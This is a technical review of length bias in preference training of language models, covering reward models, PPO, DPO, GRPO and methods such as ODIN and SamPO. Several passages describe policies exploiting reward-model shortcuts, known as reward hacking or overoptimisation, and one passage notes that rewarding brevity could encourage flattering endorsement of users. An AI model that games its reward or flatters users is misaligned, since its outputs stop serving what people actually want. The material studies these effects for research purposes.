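The preferred model also wrote longer answers, so raters may have favored length despite the instruction. But long answers tend to contain more information, so selecting by length also selects for content. A comparison with LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had chosen or written by hand, partly controls for length. The model trained on Alpaca's longest answers and the one trained on LIMA wrote answers of similar length, and GPT-4 preferred the Alpaca model 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model 28.3% of the time. As with length-only PPO, using length as the only criterion improved answers in ways other than making them longer.

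Zhao's team repeated the tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The longest answers again made better training data than the full Alpaca set, though on the 13B model they did not beat LIMA.

Choosing preferred answers by length can reduce factual accuracy, which win rates don't measure. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) tested preference pairs in which the longest answer was always preferred, and others in which the shortest was. Both rules lowered factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. Singhal's team did not measure this kind of accuracy.

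Other results show that longer answers don't always score higher. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a report on training the ChatGLM assistant, PPO added 75 tokens to the average answer and DPO added 110, but PPO's answers scored higher with GPT-4 as the judge. The report acknowledges that part of the improvement in creative writing may come from length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained the same 7B model with two newer reward models. The policy that wrote shorter answers won 52% of comparisons on average across four AI judges, and the other won 39%.

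Newer reward models also seem to depend less on length. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found correlations with length of 0.37 for the Allen AI model and 0.27 for Skywork's 8B Llama model, compared with 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model. The comparison is rough because Fein and colleagues' figures pool answers to different questions. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model chose the longest of the five 30.8% of the time, versus 20% by chance.

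Answers still grow longer in training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a successor to PPO that scores several answers to each prompt and compares them. Average length on a chat benchmark doubled, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of the training that took length into account raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so a large improvement no longer requires longer answers, at least on that benchmark.

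*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still calls the length-only experiment the cleanest precedent for quality gains that turn out to be mostly gains in length. That description is fair for small models with the noisy preference data of 2023, but newer results give little reason to assume a length reward would still match a good reward model.

It would be feasible to have people judge a model trained on length alone. For its *preference proxy evaluations*, LMArena, the group behind Chatbot Arena, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts and had each of several reward models pick the best. It trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's choices with DPO, then put the trained copies on the Arena website, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. Another copy, trained to prefer the longest of the 16 answers, would need about 2,000 votes for a comparison as precise as the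 others.

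## What happens when length is removed from the reward

If the reward model uses length only as a shortcut, then with length removed from the reward, it should predict raters' choices as well as before, and the policy should write shorter answers that people like at least as much. If longer answers win because of what they contain, the reward model's predictions or the policy's answers should get worse.

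A reward model that ignores length will disagree more often with raters who have a length bias, so lower accuracy on their labels doesn't prove that it is worse at judging content. Judging the policy's answers is a better test, as long as the judge doesn't favour length too.

### A small expert that absorbs length

Shen and colleagues train two reward models, or experts, side by side and keep only one:

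1. The main expert has 7 billion parameters and starts from the SFT model. The other has 560 million parameters and learns at a higher rate, which should make it pick up simple patterns.
2. Random noise in the small expert's input blurs the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact.
3. Both experts train together on the preference pairs, and the method multiplies their outputs (hence the name "product of experts").
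4. PPO uses the main expert alone.

In simplified form, multiplying the outputs adds the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(main expert's score gap + small expert's score gap)

The training signal for a pair is 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability that the rater would choose the answer they did. Suppose the small expert scores the longer answer two points higher and the main expert still scores both answers equally. If the rater chose the longer answer, P is 0.88 and the signal is only 0.12, whereas the signal is 0.88 if the rater chose the shorter one. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs where length mispredicts the rater's choice.

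The table gives average answer lengths on prompts from Anthropic's HH data. The lengths are presumably in characters, since the policies could write at most 512 tokens.

| Starting model | SFT model | Ordinary PPO | PPO with the main expert | Share of growth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 55% |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 51% |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 59% |

On a second set of prompts, the method removed 55% to 70% of the growth in length. When a policy starting from Alpaca was trained on the small expert alone, its answers averaged 684 characters, almost the same as with ordinary PPO, so the small expert had evidently captured most of what made the answers longer.

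The reward model's accuracy stayed at about 67%, so the part of the length signal that the method removed did not help predict raters' choices. But much of the signal remained. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ and only from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca.

Human annotators preferred the new Alpaca policy's shorter answers to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 preferred them 60% of the time. The shortcut explanation predicts people's slight preference for them. However, human annotators preferred the new policy to the SFT model only 54% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two human figures imply that ordinary PPO would have lost narrowly to the SFT model, so it was a weak baseline. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the human sample was small.

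### Separate scores for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, split the reward inside a single model. The final layer returns two numbers, a quality score and a length score, and their sum has to predict the rater's choice. An extra loss steers length into the second number:

length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

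Another term keeps the weights for the two scores orthogonal, so that the scores draw on different information. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

The team trained the model on about 22,000 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.

| | Ordinary reward model | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
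| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the rater chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the rater chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Removing the correlation with length lowered accuracy by less than a point. This is weaker evidence for a shortcut than it looks, because the quality score was still usually higher for the longer answer. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Combined with the last two rows, that means the longer answer scored higher in about 78% of pairs with the ordinary reward model and about 73% with the quality score.

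The correlation between length and reward is calculated across answers to different prompts, so it can vanish even if the model still scores longer answers to the same prompt higher. A model can lower all its scores on prompts that tend to get long answers, which cancels the correlation without changing which answer to each prompt wins. *ODIN* may have lost little accuracy because most of its preference for longer answers remained.

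The team trained many policies with different settings and plotted GPT-4's judgements against average response length. Among policies averaging 210 tokens or more, those trained on the quality score did better than others with the same average length. The SFT model averaged 220 tokens.

Eight college students then compared policies matched for length at three lengths between roughly 220 and 265 tokens, using 60 prompts at each length. They preferred the *ODIN* policy at every length, and its lead grew as the answers got longer. Their guidelines called for brevity and no repetition, so they may have been stricter about padding than ordinary users. Because the lengths matched, the result shows that the new reward improved the content of the answers, but it doesn't show that people prefer shorter ones.

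In one example from *ODIN*, a user asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy replies in 18 tokens that the sum is 8. A policy trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty uses 69 tokens to make the same correction, repeat it and offer further help.

### Pairs in which the longer answer won

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested whether such corrections go too far. They trained reward models on the WebGPT pairs with four methods: ordinary training, the balanced labels that Singhal and colleagues had tried, *ODIN*'s two scores, and a version of their own. Their version adds a third output that reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

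reward = quality score + (weight for this prompt) × length score

The last column below is an estimate that assumes raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of the test pairs, as they did in the whole dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 73% |
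| Balanced labels | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| Two scores | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 59% |

Balancing and the two-score method both more than doubled the errors on pairs where the rater had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and interpret the result as harm to questions that call for detail. But they grouped the pairs only by whether the rater chose the longer or the shorter answer, not by whether the question needed a long one. The same question could fall into either group with a different pair of answers. Any reward model that picks the longer answer less often will tend to make more errors on pairs where the rater chose the longer answer and fewer where the rater chose the shorter one.

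Overall accuracy is a fairer test, and it fell by three to four points. (The paper's accuracies and error rates imply slightly different mixes of the two groups from row to row, but this hardly changes the estimates in the last column.) The best reward model still favored length somewhat, picking the longer answer in about 59% of pairs, close to the raters' 56%. Its preference for longer answers, measured as the distance from 50%, was about 60% smaller than the ordinary model's.

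On the other two base models in the study, weighting length by prompt instead lowered accuracy by 0.3 and 1.2 points compared with ordinary training, though it still beat both of the stricter corrections.

GPT-4o then compared policies trained on these rewards with the ordinary policy, which averaged 261 tokens. The win rates count ties as half.

| Policy | Average length (tokens) | All prompts | Longer answer had won | Shorter answer had won |
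|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 198 | 33% | 30% | 36% |
| Balanced labels | 125 | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| Two scores | 206 | 48.5% | 43% | 54% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 228 | 54.5% | 55% | 54% |

The two-score policy removed 87% of the growth in length and performed about as well as the ordinary policy. Weighting length by prompt removed 52% of the growth and did slightly better. The percentages are consistent with 50 prompts in each group, which would give a margin of error of more than ten points, so only the larger gaps mean much. One of these is the balanced policy's poor result on prompts where the longer answer had won. Cutting answers to well below the SFT model's length hurt its results there, though the judge may itself favour length.

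The balanced policy lost to the ordinary policy less often than the SFT model did, even though it wrote much shorter answers than the SFT model. Preference training must therefore have improved something besides length.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Removing length from the reward doesn't always require retraining the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a curve to scores by length and subtracts it from the scores. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to learn the curve instead. Both papers report better policies, but the first bases that result on length-controlled win rates, which already discount the length that the method removes.

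Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit the reward model's neurons as it scores an answer. They find the neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks or words shared with the prompt, and replace that activity with its median value. They compare this with the fitted curve and with a fixed penalty per character. For one reward model, FsfairX, the accuracies were:

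| Test pairs | No correction | Length penalty | Fitted curve | Edited neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, longer answer is better | 95.1% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| RewardBench, shorter answer is better | 77.9% | 85.1% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| RewardBench, overall | 86.7% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| RM-Bench, correct answer has richer style | 88.4% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 89.0% |
| RM-Bench, correct answer is plainer | 49.8% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 49.0% |
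| RM-Bench, overall | 71.3% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 71.2% |

Shinoda and colleagues treat the losses in the first and fourth rows as a drawback of the two length corrections. On RewardBench, though, the corrections raised FsfairX's score by seven or eight points on pairs where the shorter answer was better and lowered it by less than two where the longer answer was better, so most of its preference for length was unnecessary. A second reward model, GRM, did about equally well on both kinds of pair before correction, and the corrections barely changed its overall score.

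An ideal reward model would be equally accurate in both RM-Bench groups. The length penalty narrowed the gap between them. The fitted curve overcorrected, so the reward model favoured plain answers about half as strongly as it had previously favoured elaborate ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because discounting length doesn't help a reward model recognise mistakes. Retraining on counterfactual pairs had a similar limit.

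The neuron edits don't help separate length from quality, because they act on five features at once and barely changed length. A Llama 3 8B policy trained on answers chosen by the edited FsfairX wrote 2,345 characters instead of 2,368. The length penalty is more informative. With FsfairX, it cut the policy's answers by 21%, lowered its raw AlpacaEval win rate from 49.7% to 46.9% and raised its length-controlled rate from 37.8% to 44.0%. When GRM chose the training answers, the same penalty cut length by 28%, to well below what Llama wrote before this training, and the raw rate fell by seven points. Only AI judges assessed these policies, so the drops in raw win rate could reflect missing content or the judges' own preference for length.

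### Optimisation that moves to another feature

Even if a correction removes length cleanly, the policy will still look for the easiest way to raise its score. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that it may then exploit some other feature that goes along with length. A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows when this happens. Suppose the reward adds up an answer's length, its confidence and its accuracy, with equal weight, and that these vary among the SFT model's answers along bell curves. Removing length from the reward then changes the policy's average accuracy by

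−cov(accuracy, length) / β

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and the covariance, cov, is positive if the SFT model's longer answers tend to be more accurate. Removing length from the reward makes the policy less accurate if cov is positive and more accurate if it is negative. The same formula applies to confidence. If longer answers hedge more, a policy that is no longer rewarded for length will sound more confident.

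The outcome therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the reward model. The paper proves that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one SFT model and do harm with another, even though every test on a fixed set of answers gives identical results. By this argument, accuracy figures like *ODIN*'s can't establish that a correction is safe, because that requires training a policy and examining what else changed.

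The researchers did this with Llama 3.2 3B, trained with GRPO against the 8B Llama model from the Skywork V2 series. They subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
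| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Losing hedges matters because accurate wording about certainty helped readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence that the reward's length signal reflected quality. With λ = 8, an answer 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gain corresponds to 94% of raters choosing the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Fein and colleagues had found only a weak correlation (0.13) between this reward model's scores and length on open-ended questions, so the penalty did far more than cancel a preference for long answers. The fall in trivia accuracy may also have a simpler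 cause than misplaced confidence, since a small model may recall a fact more reliably if it writes more before stating it.

In the training experiment, the length penalty also made no clear difference to how often the policy gave in to the user. Rewarding brevity was predicted to encourage flattery because answers that endorse the user's behaviour tend to be shorter. Across 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing a personal conflict, the endorsing answers were 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

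The researchers also retested the curve-fitting method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of these had a stronger length preference than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five now favoured longer answers. A near-zero correlation across all answers can therefore hide a preference for longer or shorter ones, as seems to have happened with *ODIN*.

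### Which prompts need the length

Bu and colleagues also tested their reward models on two other kinds of data. The last column shows how much of each ordinary reward model's advantage over guessing disappeared under the two stricter corrections.

| Test data | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced labels | Two scores | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an assistant | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 1% to 3% |
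| Open-ended questions (WebGPT) | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 26% to 35% |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59% to 61% |

Length barely helped predict choices between conversational replies, but it was quite useful for technical answers, where a complete solution often needs more room. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. In the conversations, the corrected scores still had correlations of 0.23 to 0.32 with length, so the corrections had removed less of length's influence. The Stack labels come from upvotes, and lower accuracy there doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Singhal and colleagues' balanced Stack reward model also lost accuracy, but AI judges preferred the shorter answers from the policy trained on it.

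The need for length can differ even between similar forums. Bu and colleagues found that the link between length and readers' ratings varied across Reddit communities for academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The reward model that weighted length by prompt matched these differences more closely than the two-score model did.

About half of the length added to the policies' answers seems unnecessary. Shen and colleagues removed that much or slightly more, and people mildly preferred the result. Bu and colleagues removed about half by weighting length by prompt, with no loss in GPT-4o's evaluations. Their two-score policy removed most of the rest and performed about the same overall, so the unnecessary share may be higher. These are small models trained on older preference data, and no study has used human judges to evaluate such policies separately on technical questions, where, judging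 by the labels, cutting length is most likely to remove something useful.

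## How the training algorithm itself lengthens answers

Changing the reward removes some of the growth in length, but the training algorithm also affects how much answers grow. Optimisation magnifies any preference for length in the reward. The loss, the formula that training minimises, can also treat long and short answers differently, regardless of what raters preferred.

### How a small preference becomes a large change

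The policy that earns the highest reward after the KL penalty has a known form, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use as their starting point:

π*(y|x) ∝ πSFT(y|x) · exp[r(x, y) / β]

Each answer's probability is its probability under the SFT model multiplied by a factor that rises steeply with its reward. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) makes this factor rise more steeply.

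As an illustration, suppose the SFT model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the reward rises by k for every extra token. The height of the bell curve at length L is proportional to exp[−(L − m)²/2s²]. Multiplying that by exp(kL/β) and completing the square gives

exp[−(L − m − k·s²/β)² / 2s²]

apart from a constant. This is the same bell curve, moved to the right by k·s²/β tokens. With s = 60, k = 0.002 and β = 0.04, the shift is 0.002 × 3,600 / 0.04 = 180 tokens. If the SFT model averaged 200 tokens, the optimal policy would average 380, a length that only about one in 740 of the SFT model's answers reached.

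The preference behind this change is tiny. If one answer is 60 tokens longer than another, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 53% of raters would choose it. In a set of preference pairs drawn from this SFT model, the preferred answers would average only about k·s², or 7 tokens, more than the rejected ones. Growth is therefore roughly the gap in the data divided by β:

growth in average length ≈ (average preferred length − average rejected length) / β

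This can happen even if raters don't care about length. If they reward facts, and longer answers contain more facts, the same 7-token gap leads to about the same growth, provided the rewards also follow a bell curve. Amplification can therefore explain how much answers grow, but not why raters chose the longer ones.

In real training, some answers are far longer than average, which tends to make the shift larger than in the illustration. Training also usually stops before it reaches the optimum, which partly offsets that increase.

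### When raters stop wanting more text

Suppose raters value each extra token equally up to 300 tokens and are indifferent to any beyond that. About 95% of the SFT model's answers are shorter than 300 tokens, so a reward model that rewarded every extra token equally, even past 300, would predict raters' choices almost perfectly. The policy trained on it would average 380 tokens, compared with about 297 for a policy trained on the raters' true preferences.

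The reward model in this example was accurate on nearly all the answers it learned from, but training pushed the policy towards lengths that few labels covered. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the general problem by using one reward model in place of human raters and training a second on its labels. Optimising the second model's score too far can lower the score the first model gives the answers.

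*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but PPO doubled the length of the policy's summaries. The researchers hoped to prevent such problems by averaging the scores of five reward models that started from different random seeds. Given the same 16 summaries, reward models with different seeds gave their highest scores to different summaries more than half the time. But all five rewarded longer summaries, so averaging their scores did not help.

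In that study, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in a dataset of helpful conversations were in list form, but after RLHF about half of the policy's answers were. Amplification of a visible preference doesn't explain this increase, because the gap in the data was close to zero. The reward models must have learned to credit lists in some other way, perhaps from a minority of prompts.

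Eisenstein and colleagues also used PPO to train a policy with a reward for summaries that agreed with their source. The summaries became shorter and less likely to include numbers. PPO can therefore shorten answers as well as lengthen them.

### DPO and a five per cent difference in length

DPO aims for the same optimal policy as PPO. Rearranging the formula for that policy shows which reward a given policy would be optimal for:

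r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / πSFT(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two answers to one prompt share the last term, so it cancels when DPO compares them. The loss for a preference pair is then

loss = −log σ(β · log-ratio of the preferred answer − β · log-ratio of the rejected answer)

where the log-ratio is log[π(y|x) / πSFT(y|x)]. Multiplied by β, it is the policy's implicit reward for an answer.

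In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on two sets of human preferences. The model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. The last two columns below show the rule of thumb applied to the paper's figures.

| Dataset | Preferred answers (tokens) | Rejected answers (tokens) | Predicted growth, β = 0.1 | Predicted growth, β = 0.05 |
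|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH conversations | 79.6 | 75.7 | 39 | 78 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 27 | 54 |

The predicted answers are 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as those in the data. This is a rough estimate, partly because Pythia did not write the answers in either dataset. Still, amplification of a 5% to 8% difference could account for most of the doubling that Park and colleagues treat as a sign that DPO exploits length. They also found that smaller values of β led to longer answers, as the formula predicts.

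Most of the lengthening happened early. Within the first tenth of a pass through the HH data, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and GPT-4's preference for them peaked at about the same time. The team then subtracted a fixed amount, α, from the reward for every token, which in the illustration would reduce the shift to (k − α)·s²/β. After two passes, the corrected policy won more often than the ordinary one, and its answers were little more than half as long.

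Developers still run into the problem. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's in-house model, DPO raised the average answer length from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian-language benchmark. When the developers switched to GRPO, the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers until they added a length penalty and strengthened the KL penalty.

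### Whether the implicit reward favours length

Park and colleagues also checked whether DPO's implicit reward rises with answer length. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained policies wrote. They conclude that DPO learns a length bias that appears only on unfamiliar answers.

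Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in policies that had to stay closer to the SFT model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies on simple features such as length.

Both analyses use answers that the policy wrote, which can by itself produce a correlation between length and implicit reward. The policy tends to choose tokens that it considers more likely than the SFT model does, so each token adds a little to the answer's implicit reward on average, and longer answers accumulate more. A policy that had learned only to use more commas could show the same correlation, so at least part of the 30% to 46% may have nothing to do with a preference for length. Answers from the preference data don't have this problem, because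 the policy did not choose their tokens.

Correcting for length didn't prevent the harm from excessive training. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 still preferred the length-corrected policy's summaries more often at first, then less often, as the policy moved further from the SFT model. With a tight limit on that distance, the corrected policy did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Adding up log-ratios over tokens

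DPO may also favour length because of how it calculates implicit reward. It uses the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. Lu, Li and colleagues argue that this overstates the reward when the preferred answer is longer and understates it when the preferred answer is shorter (*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, 2024).

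Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in a preferred answer by 0.02 and left the rejected answer unchanged. With β = 0.1, a 50-token preferred answer scores 0.1 higher than the rejected answer and a 200-token one scores 0.4 higher, although the gain per token is the same. The longer answer also contributes four times as many terms to the next training update.

However, the long answer's larger lead also reduces its influence, because DPO weights each pair by the predicted chance that the rater would have chosen the other answer. That chance is 47% for the short answer and 40% for the long one. The long answer still has more influence in total, but less than its number of tokens suggests.

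The sum is also mathematically correct, because the derivation of DPO uses the probability of the whole answer. A policy that fully reached the optimum would assign the right reward at any length, so any bias from summing must affect what the policy learns before it gets there, or how it generalises to answers outside the data.

Several methods replace the sum. SamPO, by Lu and colleagues, randomly picks as many tokens from each answer in a pair as the shorter one has, and adds up only those. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, uses the average per token instead, to keep length differences from affecting the reward. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO training is sensitive to length and reports that its own variant shortens answers by 10% to 40% while improving them.

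To test their argument, Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, by whether the preferred answer was the longer or the shorter one. They trained a 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model on each part and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. Before preference training, the average was 49.7.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
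| Preferred answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO did badly when the preferred answer in its training data was always shorter, and SamPO prevented this. The sharpest fall was on a test of following instructions, where DPO's score dropped from 37 to 6. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO undervalues short answers. But DPO may instead have amplified the preference for short answers in its training data and learned to write answers too short to complete the tasks.

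### The same preference pairs with different losses

A more direct way to measure the algorithm's contribution is to train one model on the same pairs with several losses. Lu and colleagues did this with the full UltraFeedback data, keeping most other settings the same for each model. The table gives average answer length in tokens and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Method | TÜLU 2 13B: length | TÜLU 2 13B: win rate | Llama 3 8B: length | Llama 3 8B: win rate |
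|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |
| DPO with averaged log-ratios | 283 | 14.5% | – | – |
| DPO with Park's length correction | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |

DPO added 110 tokens to TÜLU's average answer. SamPO removed 30% of that growth, and averaging the log-ratios instead of summing them removed 81% with almost no loss in the win rate. Both methods are meant to remove the effect of summing, so their very different results make it hard to tell how much summing contributed. Each method also changes how strongly the policy learns from the pairs, and a policy that learns less from them will usually lengthen its answers less.

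DPO did not lengthen Llama 3's answers, so summing log-ratios does not always produce longer ones. The team attributes the result to the model's earlier preference training, which may already have lengthened its answers.

Results with Pythia 2.8B are also mixed. SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens on HH conversations, compared with 250 for DPO, but its Reddit summaries averaged 70 tokens, compared with 54 for DPO. SimPO, another method that averages over tokens, cut the HH answers to 15 tokens. Some consisted only of "Sure!" where the preferred answer had offered to provide links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so its judgements are a poor check on whether answers have become too short.

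In a separate test, 30 human annotators judged answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. They accepted 78% of answers when the model was trained with SamPO and 72% when it was trained with DPO. The paper doesn't compare the lengths of these answers, so it doesn't show whether shorter answers explain the gain.

More recent figures show how much the choice of loss can matter. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares 12 preference-training methods on the same two starting models:

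| Method | Starting from an SFT model (tokens) | Starting from an instruction-tuned model (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1,254 | 580 |
| DPO | 921 | 533 |
| SimPO | 796 | 505 |
| KTO | 516 | 535 |
| CPO | 1,588 | 631 |

Among the methods trained from the SFT model, KTO produced the shortest answers and CPO, another loss for preference training, the longest. Ten of the 12 methods, including DPO, shortened answers from each starting point. The loss alone explains the threefold range in length only if every method used the same pairs and equally well-chosen settings.

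No 2026 study seems to have isolated how much the loss itself lengthens answers when models are trained on human preferences. That would require comparing losses using the same SFT model, the same preference pairs, and policies equally far from the SFT model. Pairs of equally long answers would be a useful control, since summing and averaging over tokens would then differ only by a constant factor.

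### Dividing by length in GRPO

GRPO can introduce a length bias by dividing by an answer's length. For each question, it samples a group of answers and compares each reward with the group's average:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely when its advantage A is positive and less likely when A is negative. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so every token gets a push of A / length. For a wrong answer with A = −1, the push per token is −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.0025 if it has 400. GRPO therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and it gives short correct answers a larger boost per token than long ones.

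In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a correction that removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. There were no raters and no learned reward model, so neither could have caused a length bias.

Answers grew with both versions as the model improved, but with ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. The corrected version limited this growth and substantially shortened wrong answers on five test sets. Some of the growth therefore came from the loss, though the rest may have helped the model solve problems. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones, which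 supports this explanation.

Newer algorithms handle length differently. DAPO, for example, divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group rather than by each answer's length, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains. But the training questions can matter as much as the loss. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained with GSPO, a related algorithm, wrote longer responses when it learned from two datasets together, but its responses became much shorter when it learned from only one of them.

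These experiments mainly concern the reasoning a model writes while solving a problem. Users may never read that reasoning, and a long derivation can be worthwhile if it leads to the right result, so growth in the reasoning is weak evidence about the length of answers to everyday questions.

The same division could still affect RLHF. Liu and colleagues found it in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. In RLHF, it might even slow the lengthening. If a reward model scores long answers higher, they will mostly have a positive A, and dividing by length gives them a smaller update per token than short answers with the same A.
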